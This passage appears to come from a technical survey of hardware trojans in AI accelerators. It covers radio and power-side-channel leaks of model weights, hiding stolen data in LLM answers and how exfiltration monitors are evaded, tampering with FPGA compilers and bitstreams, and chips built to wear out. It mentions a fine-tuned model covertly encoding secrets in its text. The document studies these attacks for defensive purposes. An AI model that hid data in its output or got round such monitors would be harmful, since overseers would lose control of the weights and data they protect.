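Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, leaked the weights by radio instead. Their target is an edge device with an AI accelerator and Wi-Fi on the same chip. The attacker designs or manufactures the chip and knows the structure of the customer's neural network, but not its weights. A receiver within ordinary Wi-Fi range, about 30 to 50 meters indoors, collects the weights.

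Every Wi-Fi frame, or packet, starts with a preamble, a fixed signal that helps receivers detect the frame and synchronize with it. One part of the preamble consists of 12 equally strong tones at different frequencies. The trojan hides one byte of the model in each frame:

1. It reads the next byte from the memory that holds the weights.
2. It assigns each of the byte's eight bits to one tone. For a 1 it weakens the tone by 15%, and for a 0 it leaves the tone alone.
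3. It sends the frame with the customer's data unchanged, then moves on to the next byte. After the last weight, it starts again.

The attacker's receiver averages the four tones that carry no hidden data and reads a tone below 92.5% of that average as a 1. (The paper's description of this step mistakenly swaps the 1s and 0s.) An ordinary receiver discards this part of the preamble after synchronizing. In tests, its error rate didn't change when the trojan weakened the tones by 15%, but it rose at 20% or more.

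A full-size frame takes about 322 microseconds, including waiting time and the acknowledgment, so the trojan leaks 3,105 bytes a second, or about 25 kbit/s.

| Network | Size | Time for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 8-bit weights | 0.06 MB | 20 seconds |
| LeNet-5, 32-bit weights | 0.25 MB | 79 seconds |
| YOLO11n (object detection) | 10.5 MB | 56 minutes |
| Spiking network (gestures) | 17.0 MB | 1 hour 31 minutes |
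| MobileNetV3-Large (photographs) | 21.9 MB | 1 hour 58 minutes |

These times assume that the device transmits constantly. A sensor that sent ten frames a second would take about 25 days to leak MobileNet.

With a strong signal, the receiver got fewer than one bit in 100 million wrong, and one copy was enough. At the weakest signal that supports fast Wi-Fi, it got about seven bits in 10,000 wrong, or roughly 120,000 bits in MobileNet. That many errors ruin the copy, because MobileNet's accuracy starts to fall with fewer than 18 wrong bits.

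The attacker can correct these errors by collecting several copies and taking a majority vote on each bit. With three copies, a bit comes out wrong only if at least two copies have it wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance is about:

3 × 0.0007² ≈ 0.0000015

Nine copies brought the error rate below one in 100 million, which was low enough for every network tested. For MobileNet, this would take about 18 hours.

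The trojan increased the radio circuit's logic by about 1%, from 35,751 to 36,104 units. The FPGA board had no room for an accelerator, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. The experiment therefore shows that the trojan can transmit weights, but doesn't test whether it can read them from a working accelerator. The 1% figure also excludes the wiring between the accelerator's memory and the radio.

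Barbaza and colleagues argue that a customer couldn't realistically build a receiver to inspect the preambles. But they built their own from open-source code and a commercial radio board, so a testing laboratory could probably do the same. The laboratory would still need to know which part of the signal to inspect, because another trojan could hide its data elsewhere.

### A leak trained into the network

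An accelerator with no trojan in its circuits can still leak data if the network's weights are malicious. In a 2025 demonstration on FPGAs, researchers trained a network so that each possible answer produced a distinct pattern of power consumption. Sensors elsewhere on the same FPGA, with no data connection to the network, detected the resulting voltage changes through the shared power supply. Software trained on earlier measurements then inferred the answer from these changes.

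When ten measurements were averaged, the attack recovered 89% of a digit classifier's answers, compared with 56% for a normally trained network. For a classifier of color photographs, the malicious training raised the rate from 42% to 75%. Guessing would give 10% in both cases. The training usually lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. The attack reveals only the network's answers, not its weights or inputs, and the attacker needs sensors on the victim's chip. Inspecting the silicon would not expose the attack, though a check of the bitstream might find the sensors.

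A language model can similarly leak secrets through the text it generates. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) considers a financial institution that runs an open model on its own machines to keep its data private. If an attacker has fine-tuned the model, the model can encode secrets from its prompts in its choice of words, and the attacker can decode them from text the institution publishes.

### How long a theft takes

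The time needed to steal a model depends on its size and on the speed of the hidden channel:

time = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ bits per second

For 8-bit weights, this gives:

| Speed | One million weights | One trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kbit/s | 2.2 hours | About 250 years |
| 25 kbit/s (the Wi-Fi trojan) | 5 minutes | About 10 years |
| 1 Mbit/s | 8 seconds | 93 days |
| 1 Gbit/s | 0.008 seconds | 2.2 hours |

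A slow channel is therefore a serious threat to a small edge model but nearly useless for copying a very large one.

Compression can shorten these times. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that a thief can compress a model much more heavily than someone who has to run the compressed version, because the thief can repair the damage later with more training. They compressed a language model of 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. After retraining on about 0.01% as much text as the original training used, it scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, down from 56.5%. At 1.15 bits per weight, the 93 days in the table would fall to 13.

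The evidence for larger models is weaker. Compressing a seven-billion-weight model to 1.52 bits per weight lowered its score on the same test from 70.5% to 48.5%, although it got far less retraining. The suggestion that compression could exceed 100-fold is based on how closely a 70-billion-weight model's compressed weights matched the originals. Brown and colleagues didn't run full tests of that model's abilities.

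The method also has to sort groups of weights into clusters, which takes far more computation than a trojan of a few thousand gates could do. A small circuit could drop the last few bits of each weight, but heavier compression would probably require malicious software on the server too.

### Getting out of a datacenter

In a datacenter, each chip holds only part, or a shard, of a large model. A trillion 8-bit weights take up a terabyte, so a GPU with 288 GB of memory could hold at most 29% of them. An attacker who altered the chip's design would have a trojan in every GPU, and the GPUs could leak in parallel. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. At 1 kbit/s each, 10,000 chips would leak a trillion weights in about nine days, while a single 1 kbit/s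 channel would take about 250 years. The chips would have to leak different parts, and the attacker would have to work out how the parts fit together.

Brown and colleagues tested a defense against stealing a model's weights piece by piece. The owner regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't match. They found that an attacker could undo the transformation for a single layer, but recovering the whole model was much harder.

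A datacenter GPU also has no radio, so its data leaves the building through a host computer and network links that the operator can monitor and limit. Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that the size of model weights gives defenders an advantage they don't have with emails or source code. If the only cable out is limited to 100 GB a day, even an attacker with full control of the GPUs can't steal data faster than that.

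But the limit has to leave room for customers' traffic. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a later post on the same idea, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day. A trillion-weight model is about that size, so a limit at that level would delay a theft by only a day. Compressing the text before it leaves would allow a lower limit. A reader objects in a comment on the post that an attack using the entire limit would make every customer's request fail, and someone would notice. A cautious attacker could use only the spare capacity and whatever fits inside genuine answers.

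In a 2025 report on new security measures, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described preliminary limits on outgoing data. It expected these limits to become strict enough over time to make stealing the weights undetected very difficult, even on badly compromised systems. The security standard behind the report excludes nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders, the groups most likely to be able to alter a datacenter chip. The limits would still slow a trojan that leaks weights, because they apply to all outgoing data however the attacker obtained it.

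### Hiding data in a model's answers

The model's answers have to leave the datacenter, so they are an obvious place to hide stolen data. The attacker could open accounts as an ordinary customer and decode the replies. Brown and colleagues estimate how long this would take for a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights. They assume 200,000 accounts that each receive ten pages of text a day, with hidden data making up a tenth of the bits:

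2.88 × 10¹³ bits ÷ (240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 bits per day) = 6,000 days

Compressing the weights 32-fold would cut this to about 190 days. If each account also received one image a day, and images could carry the same share of hidden data, the theft would take less than four days.

A language model usually chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so an attacker who controls the choice can hide data in the text. If "big" and "large" both fit, for example, the attacker can use one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. The random choice depends on a starting number called a seed, so the operator can re-run a sample of answers on a trusted machine with the same seed and look for tokens that differ.

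Rounding also causes a few differences, and an attacker can hide among them. *DiFR* (2025) presents a test of whether the differences are larger than numerical noise would explain. Using a closely related method, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that an attacker avoiding detection on a 30-billion-weight model could use less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity. Stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one, and a newer model might have replaced it by then. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that specially written prompts can halve this 200-fold slowdown.

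A patient attacker might change so few tokens that no single answer looks suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore combine evidence from many answers. In tests on four models, their monitor always detected the leak when the attacker didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knew the seed could make the leak harder to detect by altering only tokens that were nearly tied, where rounding errors are common. On one model, the monitor caught such a leak after about 85 answers. On another, it failed to detect a slightly faster leak, of 0.03 bits per token, in 250 answers.

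At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 270 trillion tokens. If a token averages four bytes, a service producing 1 TB of text a day would need almost three years to send that many, even if every answer carried hidden data.

Both teams assumed a compromised server and ran their tests in software. A hardware trojan would also have to find the logits among the chip's other data and change them at the right moment. To be as hard to detect as the attacker who knows the seed, it would need the sampling software's random numbers. The operator's trusted machine should use a different chip design from the server's, since otherwise both could contain the same trojan.

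### Small secrets

A trojan doesn't have to steal the whole model. Some other targets are small enough for even a very slow channel:

| Target | Size | Time at 1 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 0.3 seconds |
| Prompt of 1,000 tokens, 16 bits each | 16,000 bits | 16 seconds |
| 8,192 activations, 16 bits each | 131,072 bits | 2.2 minutes |
| Adapter with 10 million 16-bit weights | 160 million bits | 44 hours |

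Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker who has copied an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key to read them. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. But an accelerator may never handle the key to a backup. A chip that encrypts its external memory holds a key for that memory, but this key is useful only to someone who can also copy the encrypted data.

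Activations could reveal something about a customer's input, though the trojan would have to pick the right ones out of a huge stream. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that customizes a larger model, is worth stealing if the larger model is public or the attacker already has it.

A trojan could also leak small secrets by slightly delaying some replies. This could send one bit per reply, so a 256-bit key would take at least 256 replies. The text wouldn't change, so re-running the answers would show no differences. Rinberg and colleagues exclude timing and other side channels from their analysis, but recommend that operators send replies at a steady pace, hide their true length, and block any outgoing message that doesn't match an incoming request.

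### Signs of a leak

The Wi-Fi trojan would make the strength of the preamble's tones vary from frame to frame, although the Wi-Fi standard fixes it. If a language model's answers contained hidden data, more tokens would differ on a re-run than rounding would cause, unless the model itself had learned to leak. The re-run would then match. A timing leak would add delays that the workload doesn't cause. Inside the chip, an investigator could look for reads of the weight memory that no calculation needs, but a trojan that copied weights during normal reads would add no extra reads.

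## FPGA accelerators: tampering through design tools, bitstreams and bought-in cores

An attacker can put a hardware trojan into an FPGA accelerator without access to a chip factory. The accelerator exists only as a series of files until the FPGA loads it, so anyone who can alter those files, or the software that writes them, can alter the circuit.

Much of the research uses FPGAs, partly because researchers can run a trojan on a development board and change it the next day, whereas a custom chip needs a foundry. The other reason is that the model often exists before the circuit does, as with FINN, the compiler that Ahmed and colleagues attacked.

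Both conveniences limit what the results show about manufactured chips. A working FPGA trojan doesn't show that an attacker could have designed it before the model existed. Nor does it show that the trojan would go undetected in an inspection of the silicon, because the FPGA's silicon is unaltered. An FPGA also tends to have spare room. The larger of the two clean designs in the FINN-Tro tests used only 47.87% of the chip's lookup tables. The owner can also remove the trojan by loading a clean bitstream.

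### From trained model to bitstream

FINN's *Command Line Entry*, a page of the compiler's documentation, describes a typical build. The user supplies a trained, quantized model. FINN simplifies it, assigns each layer to a hardware block and writes code for each block, either directly in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, or in C++, which high-level synthesis converts to Verilog. FINN then joins the blocks and adds standard circuits that move data to and from memory, and the FPGA maker's software produces the bitstream.

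| Step | Who could change the circuit | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Training and quantizing | The model's supplier, but only through the weights | Accuracy on test data |
| Compiling the model into code | A developer of the compiler, or an intruder who alters the installed copy | Output for a test input, if the user turns this on |
| High-level synthesis | A rogue employee of the toolmaker, or an intruder | Simulation with test inputs |
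| Adding bought-in cores | The core's supplier, or an intruder who swaps the file | Simulation, plus a review if the source is readable |
| Producing the bitstream | A rogue employee of the toolmaker, or an intruder | Timing reports, sometimes a comparison with the Verilog |
| Storing and loading the bitstream | Anyone who can reach the memory chip, the update system or the configuration port | Encryption or a signature, if the owner turns it on |

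FINN's *Builder* lists five points where the compiler can check its output against an expected answer. The first three checks use Python, the fourth uses C++, and the last simulates the joined Verilog. All are optional, and none covers the bitstream.

Polian, Becker and Regazzoni, in *Trojans in Early Design Steps*, consider a break-in more likely than sabotage by a major toolmaker, because the toolmaker would be risking its whole business. An intruder on a customer's network could replace one module of the design software, or perhaps only change its default settings. The intruder could also replace clean cores in the company's library with altered ones. But a malicious tool must recognize a circuit worth attacking, generate a payload that fits and get past later checks, without supervision and in designs its author has never seen. A compiler for neural networks makes the first task easy,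 because it already has information about what each block is for.

A bought-in core is a simpler target because its supplier knows the circuit in advance. Some cores arrive only as a bitstream file, so the buyer has no source code to review. Writing such a trojan may also be getting easier. The *CITADEL* system uses a language model to help insert trojans into circuit code, and all of its trojans stayed hidden under large-scale random simulation. The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), guidance for US military projects that use FPGAs, lists threats including compromised cores, swapped configuration files and altered design software. According to HSToday's *NSA Releases Series on Protecting DoD Microelectronics from Adversary Influence*, the agency has also published a procedure for reviewing bought-in cores for trojans.

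### FINN-Tro: a clean model and an altered circuit

Ahmed and colleagues released FINN-Tro in September 2026. The user can test the model thoroughly, but FINN-Tro tampers with the circuit that the compiler generates from it. The attack alters the compiler so that it marks the last layer's block when assigning layers to hardware, then adds the trojan when writing that block's C++ code.

Normally, the last block sends its logits straight to the circuit that picks the highest one. The altered block stores all the logits in a small buffer, changes them if the trigger is active, and then passes them on.

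The trigger counts inputs. In periodic mode, the payload acts on every *N*th input. In persistent mode, it acts on the *N*th input and all later ones. The team set *N* to 5 and combined each mode with three payloads:

- Bias addition adds 255 to the logit of class 3, which makes class 3 the answer.
- Logit swap exchanges the logits of two classes.
- Bias subtraction takes 255 from the logit of class 3, stopping at zero.

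They ran the six versions on a PYNQ-Z1, a development board with a Xilinx Zynq-7000 chip. One network classified MNIST digits and the other CIFAR-10 photographs, in batches of 1,000 images.

| Payload | Trigger | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Bias addition | Periodic | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Bias addition | Persistent | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Logit swap | Periodic | 89.67% | 81.38% |
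| Logit swap | Persistent | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Bias subtraction | Periodic | 91.43% | 83.29% |
| Bias subtraction | Persistent | 84.33% | 78.84% |

The accuracy losses follow almost directly from the settings. Both datasets have ten classes, so a persistent swap spoils about 20% of the answers and a persistent subtraction about 10%. The periodic versions cause roughly a fifth as much loss because they act on one input in five. For periodic bias addition on MNIST, the expected accuracy is 0.8 × 92.96% + 0.2 × 10% = 76.4%, close to the measured 76.20%.

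FINN's checks missed the trojan because they simulated one input and then reset the circuit, so the counter never reached five. Ahmed and colleagues write that the compiler's verification supports only a single input, but FINN's documentation only recommends using one, because simulating the Verilog is slow. Simulating a few dozen inputs in a row without a reset would probably have exposed all six versions, and an accuracy test on the finished board would certainly have exposed the worst of them.

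The researchers point out that a real attacker would choose a larger *N*. The MNIST design processes about 738,000 images a second, so a tester could run a billion through the board in 23 minutes. The CIFAR-10 design processes 1,995 a second and would need almost six days. Adding ten bits to the counter would make either test about 1,000 times as long. But a very large *N* can also prevent the trojan from ever activating, because reloading the FPGA resets the count. A device that ran the CIFAR-10 design and restarted every day could process at most 172 million images between restarts, so a trojan set to activate on the billionth image never would.

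The trojan added between 850 and 922 lookup tables to the MNIST design (up to 6.71%) and between 211 and 635 to the CIFAR-10 design (up to 2.50%). The number of flip-flops, which each store one bit, rose by up to 7.49% and 3.98% respectively. The slowest altered version processed 3.5% fewer images per second than the clean design. Only someone with a clean build of the same model could see these differences. Even then, total power would be little help, because the reported figure was slightly lower than the clean design's in ten of the twelve altered designs. These power differences probably come from how the software happened to lay out each circuit.

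Other compilers face similar attacks. Ahmed and colleagues cite 2025 work on Gemmini, another accelerator generator, in which hidden instructions changed individual bits of a model's parameters.

### The input interception attack

An earlier attack used the network's activations as the trigger. In *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures*, Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan (2019) consider a model owner who hires an outside company to build the circuit. The company receives the model and a small set of validation images for checking its work, but no training data.

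The attacker runs 100 validation images through the simulated circuit and records the outputs of the first fully connected layer, then picks values that are rare but possible, between three and four standard deviations from the average. In the test network, these were roughly 1,833 to 1,943 and −1,906 to −1,746. When any output of that layer falls within either range, the trojan replaces the next input image with one stored in the circuit, so the network correctly classifies the stored image instead of the real input. The trojan then resets itself.

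Like a counter, this trigger needs no special image but doesn't let the attacker choose which image gets the wrong answer. The attacker also can't easily set in advance how often it activates. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 0.26% of values lie between three and four standard deviations from the average. If a layer had 100 independent outputs, at least one would fall in that range for about 23% of images, but in a test of 1,000 images, the trojan activated 20 times, or 2%.

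Even a 2% trigger rate is high for a trojan that has to pass an acceptance test, because a set of 100 images would have about an 87% chance of setting it off at least once. The attacker could avoid this by choosing a range that none of the owner's validation images reach, but the owner could test with images the attacker has never seen.

The circuit for LeNet, a digit classifier, grew from 42,360 to 42,741 lookup tables, or 0.9%. The circuit for CIFAR-10 photographs grew from 16,777 to 17,141, or about 2%. Neither circuit became noticeably slower.

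Odetola and colleagues suggest two defenses but do not test them. The owner could randomly rescale the brightness of the validation images, so that the attacker sees a misleading range of values, or split the layers among several unrelated companies. Splitting may not be enough, because the later attack that shuffles blocks of weights works even for a designer who sees only part of the network.

### Malicious high-level synthesis

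FINN-Tro alters the code that goes into high-level synthesis, but the synthesis tool can also insert the trojan. In *Black-Hat High-Level Synthesis* (2018), Pilato, Basu and colleagues altered the open-source tool Bambu to insert three kinds of trojan. One adds idle steps to a calculation, which slowed a signal-processing circuit by up to 17%. Another makes unused arithmetic units do pointless work, which raised one circuit's power consumption by more than 20%. The third weakens encryption by skipping some of its rounds.

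The first two start after 65,536 runs and never change a result, so comparing results would not reveal them. An equivalence checker tests mathematically whether two descriptions of a circuit behave the same. It would not reveal them either, because checkers for high-level synthesis are designed to ignore differences in timing. Equivalence checking works better later in the build, when software turns the Verilog into gates. Pilato and colleagues tried a commercial checker on two known attacks by that software, and it detected both. But a checker used at that stage treats the Verilog as correct, so it would miss a trojan that was already there.

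*Revisiting Black-Hat HLS* describes a later countermeasure that uses the tool's own record of what each unit does and when to find pointless operations. A tool that falsified this record might still escape detection. Malicious tools can also keep a trojan out of any file an engineer might read. Engineers Australia describes an attack by researchers at TU Wien in which a hacked tool adds the trojan only to the copy of the design in the computer's memory.

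### Changing a finished bitstream

An attacker can alter the bitstream after the design is built. FPGA makers keep the bitstream format secret, but this offers little protection. In *Insights into the Mind of a Trojan Designer*, Ender, Swierczynski and colleagues (2019) took 2.6 hours of computing to work out how one Xilinx chip's bitstream encodes its wiring. The layout is so repetitive that they needed to test only a small share of the connections. Testing each one separately would have taken about 381 days.

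An attacker can tamper with an FPGA design without understanding all of it. In *Patching FPGAs*, Puschner, Becker and colleagues (2024) identify the few signals they need, place a ready-made circuit in unused parts of the chip and connect it to those signals. The original circuit keeps its layout and timing. In tests on a security chip design, their additions leaked an encryption key and changed the processor's instructions. They didn't test a neural network accelerator, where the attacker would first have to find the signals that carry the logits or weights.

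*The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2021) describes an attack that breaks the encryption meant to prevent such changes on Xilinx's widely used 7-Series chips. The attack makes the chip decrypt its own bitstream, which took 3 hours and 42 minutes on one model, and lets the attacker create altered bitstreams that the chip accepts as genuine. It requires only access to a configuration port, which some systems expose over a network. Xilinx confirmed that it couldn't fix the flaw without changing the silicon. The newer UltraScale chips resisted this attack.

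### Checks during the build

A reproducible build always gives the same output from the same source files, so two people can build the accelerator on separate machines and compare the bitstreams byte by byte. Mender's *Building and packaging FPGA bitstreams for the Zynq-7000 (without Vivado!)* reports identical results for the PYNQ-Z1's chip family using fixed versions of open-source tools. FINN normally relies on the FPGA maker's software to build the bitstream.

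The comparison would expose an intruder who altered the tools on one machine, but it would miss a trojan in the official release, since both machines would produce the same bad bitstream. *Building a Trustworthy Computing Platform* (Somlo, 2019) describes a cross-check in which a second, trusted compiler rebuilds the suspect one from source. This can expose a trojan hidden in the compiled program, but someone would have to read the source code to find one that a rogue FINN developer had written there.

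Comparing the circuit's outputs with the model's after each stage can also narrow down where a trojan entered. If the C++ output matches the model's but the Verilog output doesn't, the fault entered between those two stages. The comparison should cover all the logits, run many inputs without a reset and end with a test on the programmed board, because simulation takes place before the bitstream exists. It would still miss a trojan whose counter runs longer than the test, a trigger that needs a particular input the test doesn't include, and payloads that affect only speed or power. *FuCE* (Debnath, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2021) uses software to search for inputs that reach rarely used parts of a design, which makes hidden triggers more likely to be found. Formal verification, covered later, tries to rule them out mathematically.

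Signing a bitstream lets the FPGA reject a file that someone changed afterwards. The PYNQ-Z1's chip family supports public-key signatures, but Ender and colleagues note that ordinary 7-Series chips don't. *JustSTART* (2024) reports a way around signature checking on UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips. A signature would not stop FINN-Tro, because the developer would unknowingly sign a bitstream that already contained the trojan.

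### Signs of a trojan from the build

FINN-Tro would produce wrong logits at a fixed count, regardless of the input, and reloading the FPGA would restart the count. The input interception attack would return the answer for a picture that nobody submitted, just after an input with an unusually large activation. The affected picture would get its normal answer if it were run again alone. Pilato's first two trojans would make a circuit run slower or use more power after a fixed number of runs. A circuit added to a finished bitstream would occupy parts of the FPGA that the original design leaves empty.

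## Degrading or disabling a fleet of accelerators

The trojan that Pilato and colleagues used to slow a circuit works regardless of what the circuit is calculating. An attacker who only wants to stop, slow or wear out accelerators can ignore the semantic gap, because the attack doesn't depend on particular values. Such payloads therefore suit a datacenter GPU better than most of the attacks described so far.

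| Payload | What the owner would notice | What the owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the chip | It no longer responds | Restart it, which helps only if the trojan stays off and has damaged nothing |
| Slow it down | Jobs take longer but give correct results | Time the chips and replace the slow ones |
| Raise its error rate | Crashes, failed jobs or worse answers | Repeat work on other chips to find the faulty ones |
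| Wear it out | Nothing for a year or more, then errors | Run the chip more slowly or replace it |

Stopping the chip probably takes the least circuitry, since the clock and reset signals already reach every part of it. A Trojan can also slow the chip down. When thousands of chips share a job and wait for each other after every step, one chip that takes 10% longer makes the whole job take 10% longer.

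### Choosing the moment

| Trigger | What the attacker must do | What could set it off early |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Choose the date before the chip is made | A wrong clock on the host computer |
| Counter | Predict how long chips run between restarts | A long test or an unusually busy machine |
| Message | Get an exact pattern to every chip | Ordinary data that happens to match |
| Special instruction | Run a program on every chip | A test that tries unusual instructions |

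With a date trigger, the attacker needs no contact with the chip after its sale, but has to choose the date years ahead and can't cancel the attack. If the accelerator doesn't keep the date itself, the trojan has to get it from the host computer. A tester could then expose the trojan by setting the host's clock forward.

A counter needs no outside information. At 1 GHz, a 32-bit counter fills up in 4.3 seconds and a 56-bit counter in 2.3 years. But if restarts reset the count, as they do on an FPGA, the 56-bit counter would never fill up on a server that restarts every few months. Heidary and Joardar's *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (March 2026) mentions an earlier design that uses gradual transistor aging as its timer. Aging continues across restarts, but its rate depends on heat and workload, so the attacker couldn't set a precise date.

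Triggering the trojan with a message lets the attacker decide later when to attack, provided the message reaches the chips. If an online service sends each request to one of 10,000 chips at random, about 7,000 triggering requests would reach half of them, but reaching them all would take roughly 98,000. A 64-bit pattern would be too short for a trojan that permanently stops the chip, because chance matches, at the earlier estimate of one per chip every 213 days, would disable half the fleet within five months.

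To use a special instruction, the attacker has to run code on the chip. Anyone who rents a GPU from a public cloud can do that, though only on the GPUs they rent. If a company runs only its own software on its own machines, the attacker has to break into that software first.

### Why one use may be enough

A trojan that steals weights or changes answers must stay hidden to remain useful, but a shutdown trojan needs to stay hidden only until the shutdown. If an attacker stopped most of a country's accelerators on one day, such as during a war, finding the trojan afterward would not restore them. Spare chips of the same design would contain the same trojan, and the manufacturer would need time to fix the design and make new chips.

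The attacker could probably shut down a fleet only once, since owners everywhere would then stop trusting the chip. A date trigger would also disable any chips of that type belonging to the attacker's own side. These drawbacks make a mass shutdown more plausible as an act of war than as a crime, although a criminal could stop a few chips and demand money to spare the rest.

The attacker could instead make the chips fail a few at a time. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 chips normally loses 5% a year, or about 42 a month. Chance would typically move the monthly figure up or down by six or seven, so five extra failures a month wouldn't stand out. Over a year, the 60 extra failures would be nearly three times the typical random variation, enough to raise suspicion if the operator knows the normal rate. That rate may be unknown for a new type of chip, and if every customer's chips contain the trojan,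 the manufacturer's failure statistics include its effects.

But 60 chips are only 0.6% of the fleet, and the operator can replace them. To do serious harm quickly, the attacker has to cause more failures than could pass as ordinary. A trojan that raises the error rate is also somewhat hard to distinguish from ordinary faults, because faulty chips already cause silent data corruption, meaning wrong results with no error reported.

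### Wear built into the wiring

Heidary and Joardar's own attack wears out a chip without adding any circuitry. A multiplier consists largely of adders, many of which add three bits at a time. The order of the bits doesn't affect the sum, since 1 + 1 + 0 and 1 + 0 + 1 both make 2. But each input connects to different transistors, so swapping two input wires changes how heavily each transistor is used.

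PMOS transistors, one of the two common types, age while their input is 0, as electric charge gets trapped at a boundary inside them and makes them switch more slowly. A dishonest foundry or seller of design blocks could wire a multiplier's adders so that signals that are often 0 go to transistors on the multiplier's slowest path. The multiplier would give correct results in factory tests but then age unusually fast.

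Errors begin when a result arrives after the clock tick that collects it. Suppose a new multiplier needs 1 nanosecond and normal aging adds 0.15 over four years, so the manufacturer allows 1.15. In the simulations, rewiring every adder on the slowest path of one 8-bit multiplier added a further 29% over the same period:

1 + 0.15 + 0.29 = 1.44 nanoseconds

The chip would now collect some results 0.29 nanoseconds too early. Inputs that don't use a slow path would still give correct results.

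Heidary and Joardar simulated the multipliers in a 22-nanometer process and applied the resulting errors to neural networks. After four years, accuracy had fallen by an average of 51% in image networks, 26% in graph networks (which process linked data, such as the atoms in a molecule), and 14% in transformers (the design behind most language models). These figures are evidently percentage points, because the paper describes a fall from 86% to 56% as a 30% drop.

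The averages for graph networks and transformers each come from a single network. The transformer, BERT, classified sentences as positive or negative, a task where guessing is right about half the time. Heidary and Joardar expect larger losses on harder language tasks, but they didn't test any.

The attacker can rewire only part of the multiplier. Altering just the slowest path made results late for 3% of all possible inputs and lowered one image network's accuracy by 40 points. Altering every adder raised these figures to 16% and 55 points, but made the change easier to spot on inspection. In the same simulation, two earlier wear-out trojans made results late for 7% and 2% of inputs, and the more damaging one needed extra circuitry.

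The size of the losses depends on the timing margin. Heidary and Joardar assume a fixed margin that exactly covers four years of normal aging. Real chips also need margin for voltage dips and temperature rises, and any unused part of it would delay the errors. In the example above, running the clock about 20% slower would give the multiplier enough time again. A chip that monitored its own timing and adjusted its clock could therefore run more slowly instead of making errors.

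The losses also depend on how long the owner keeps the chip. Accuracy stayed nearly level in the first years, until aging had used up the margin. An operator who replaced accelerators after two or three years might never see the errors, but a car or medical device that used the same chip for ten years would be more exposed. Heidary and Joardar only simulated their chips, with larger transistors than those in current datacenter GPUs, so the four-year figures are weak evidence of how soon a GPU would fail.

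Still, the attack would be hard to recognize in a fleet. Transistors vary slightly from one chip to the next, so the altered chips would start to fail at different times. The failures would look like ordinary wear because the chips would have actually worn out, only earlier than expected.

### The dispute over kill switches

A kill switch lets someone disable a device remotely. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an AI chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that US AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in NVIDIA's chips. The quoted statement contains no technical evidence.

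The claim may have grown out of American proposals. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, a US lawmaker had recently proposed requiring AI chips to verify their location and restricting when they could start up, to prevent smuggling to China. A chip that cannot start in the wrong place would have a disabling feature, but one required by a public law. The proposal is not evidence that existing chips have such a feature.

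NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied in August, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that the company's GPUs contain any of these and argues against adding them, since hackers could take control of a built-in switch. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read the encrypted messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in the chip.

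NVIDIA's denial is evidence about what the company intended to put in its chips, but it can't rule out a trojan that a supplier, a factory or a rogue employee added without the company's knowledge. China's regulator would need to show a circuit or a repeatable test to establish that the H20 has a kill switch.

US lawmakers have since concentrated on tracking. A House committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of the act becoming law, exported AI chips would need a "chip security mechanism" to help verify whether anyone had diverted them illegally. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections would count. The government could later require stronger mechanisms. The strictest tracking option would make a GPU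 signal its location when it comes online.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm his account.

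In December 2025, NVIDIA announced optional software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their GPUs, and repeated that its chips contain no tracking hardware or kill switches. TechSpot reported that the software can show where a GPU is but can't disable it. A year later, NVIDIA made the software compulsory for cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department will be able to audit the location data. This goes beyond the optional, user-controlled software that NVIDIA defended in 2025, but it still gives nobody a way to turn off a chip.

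The tracking bill was not yet law in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on December 4 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill, and that the defense bill's text could appear within days.

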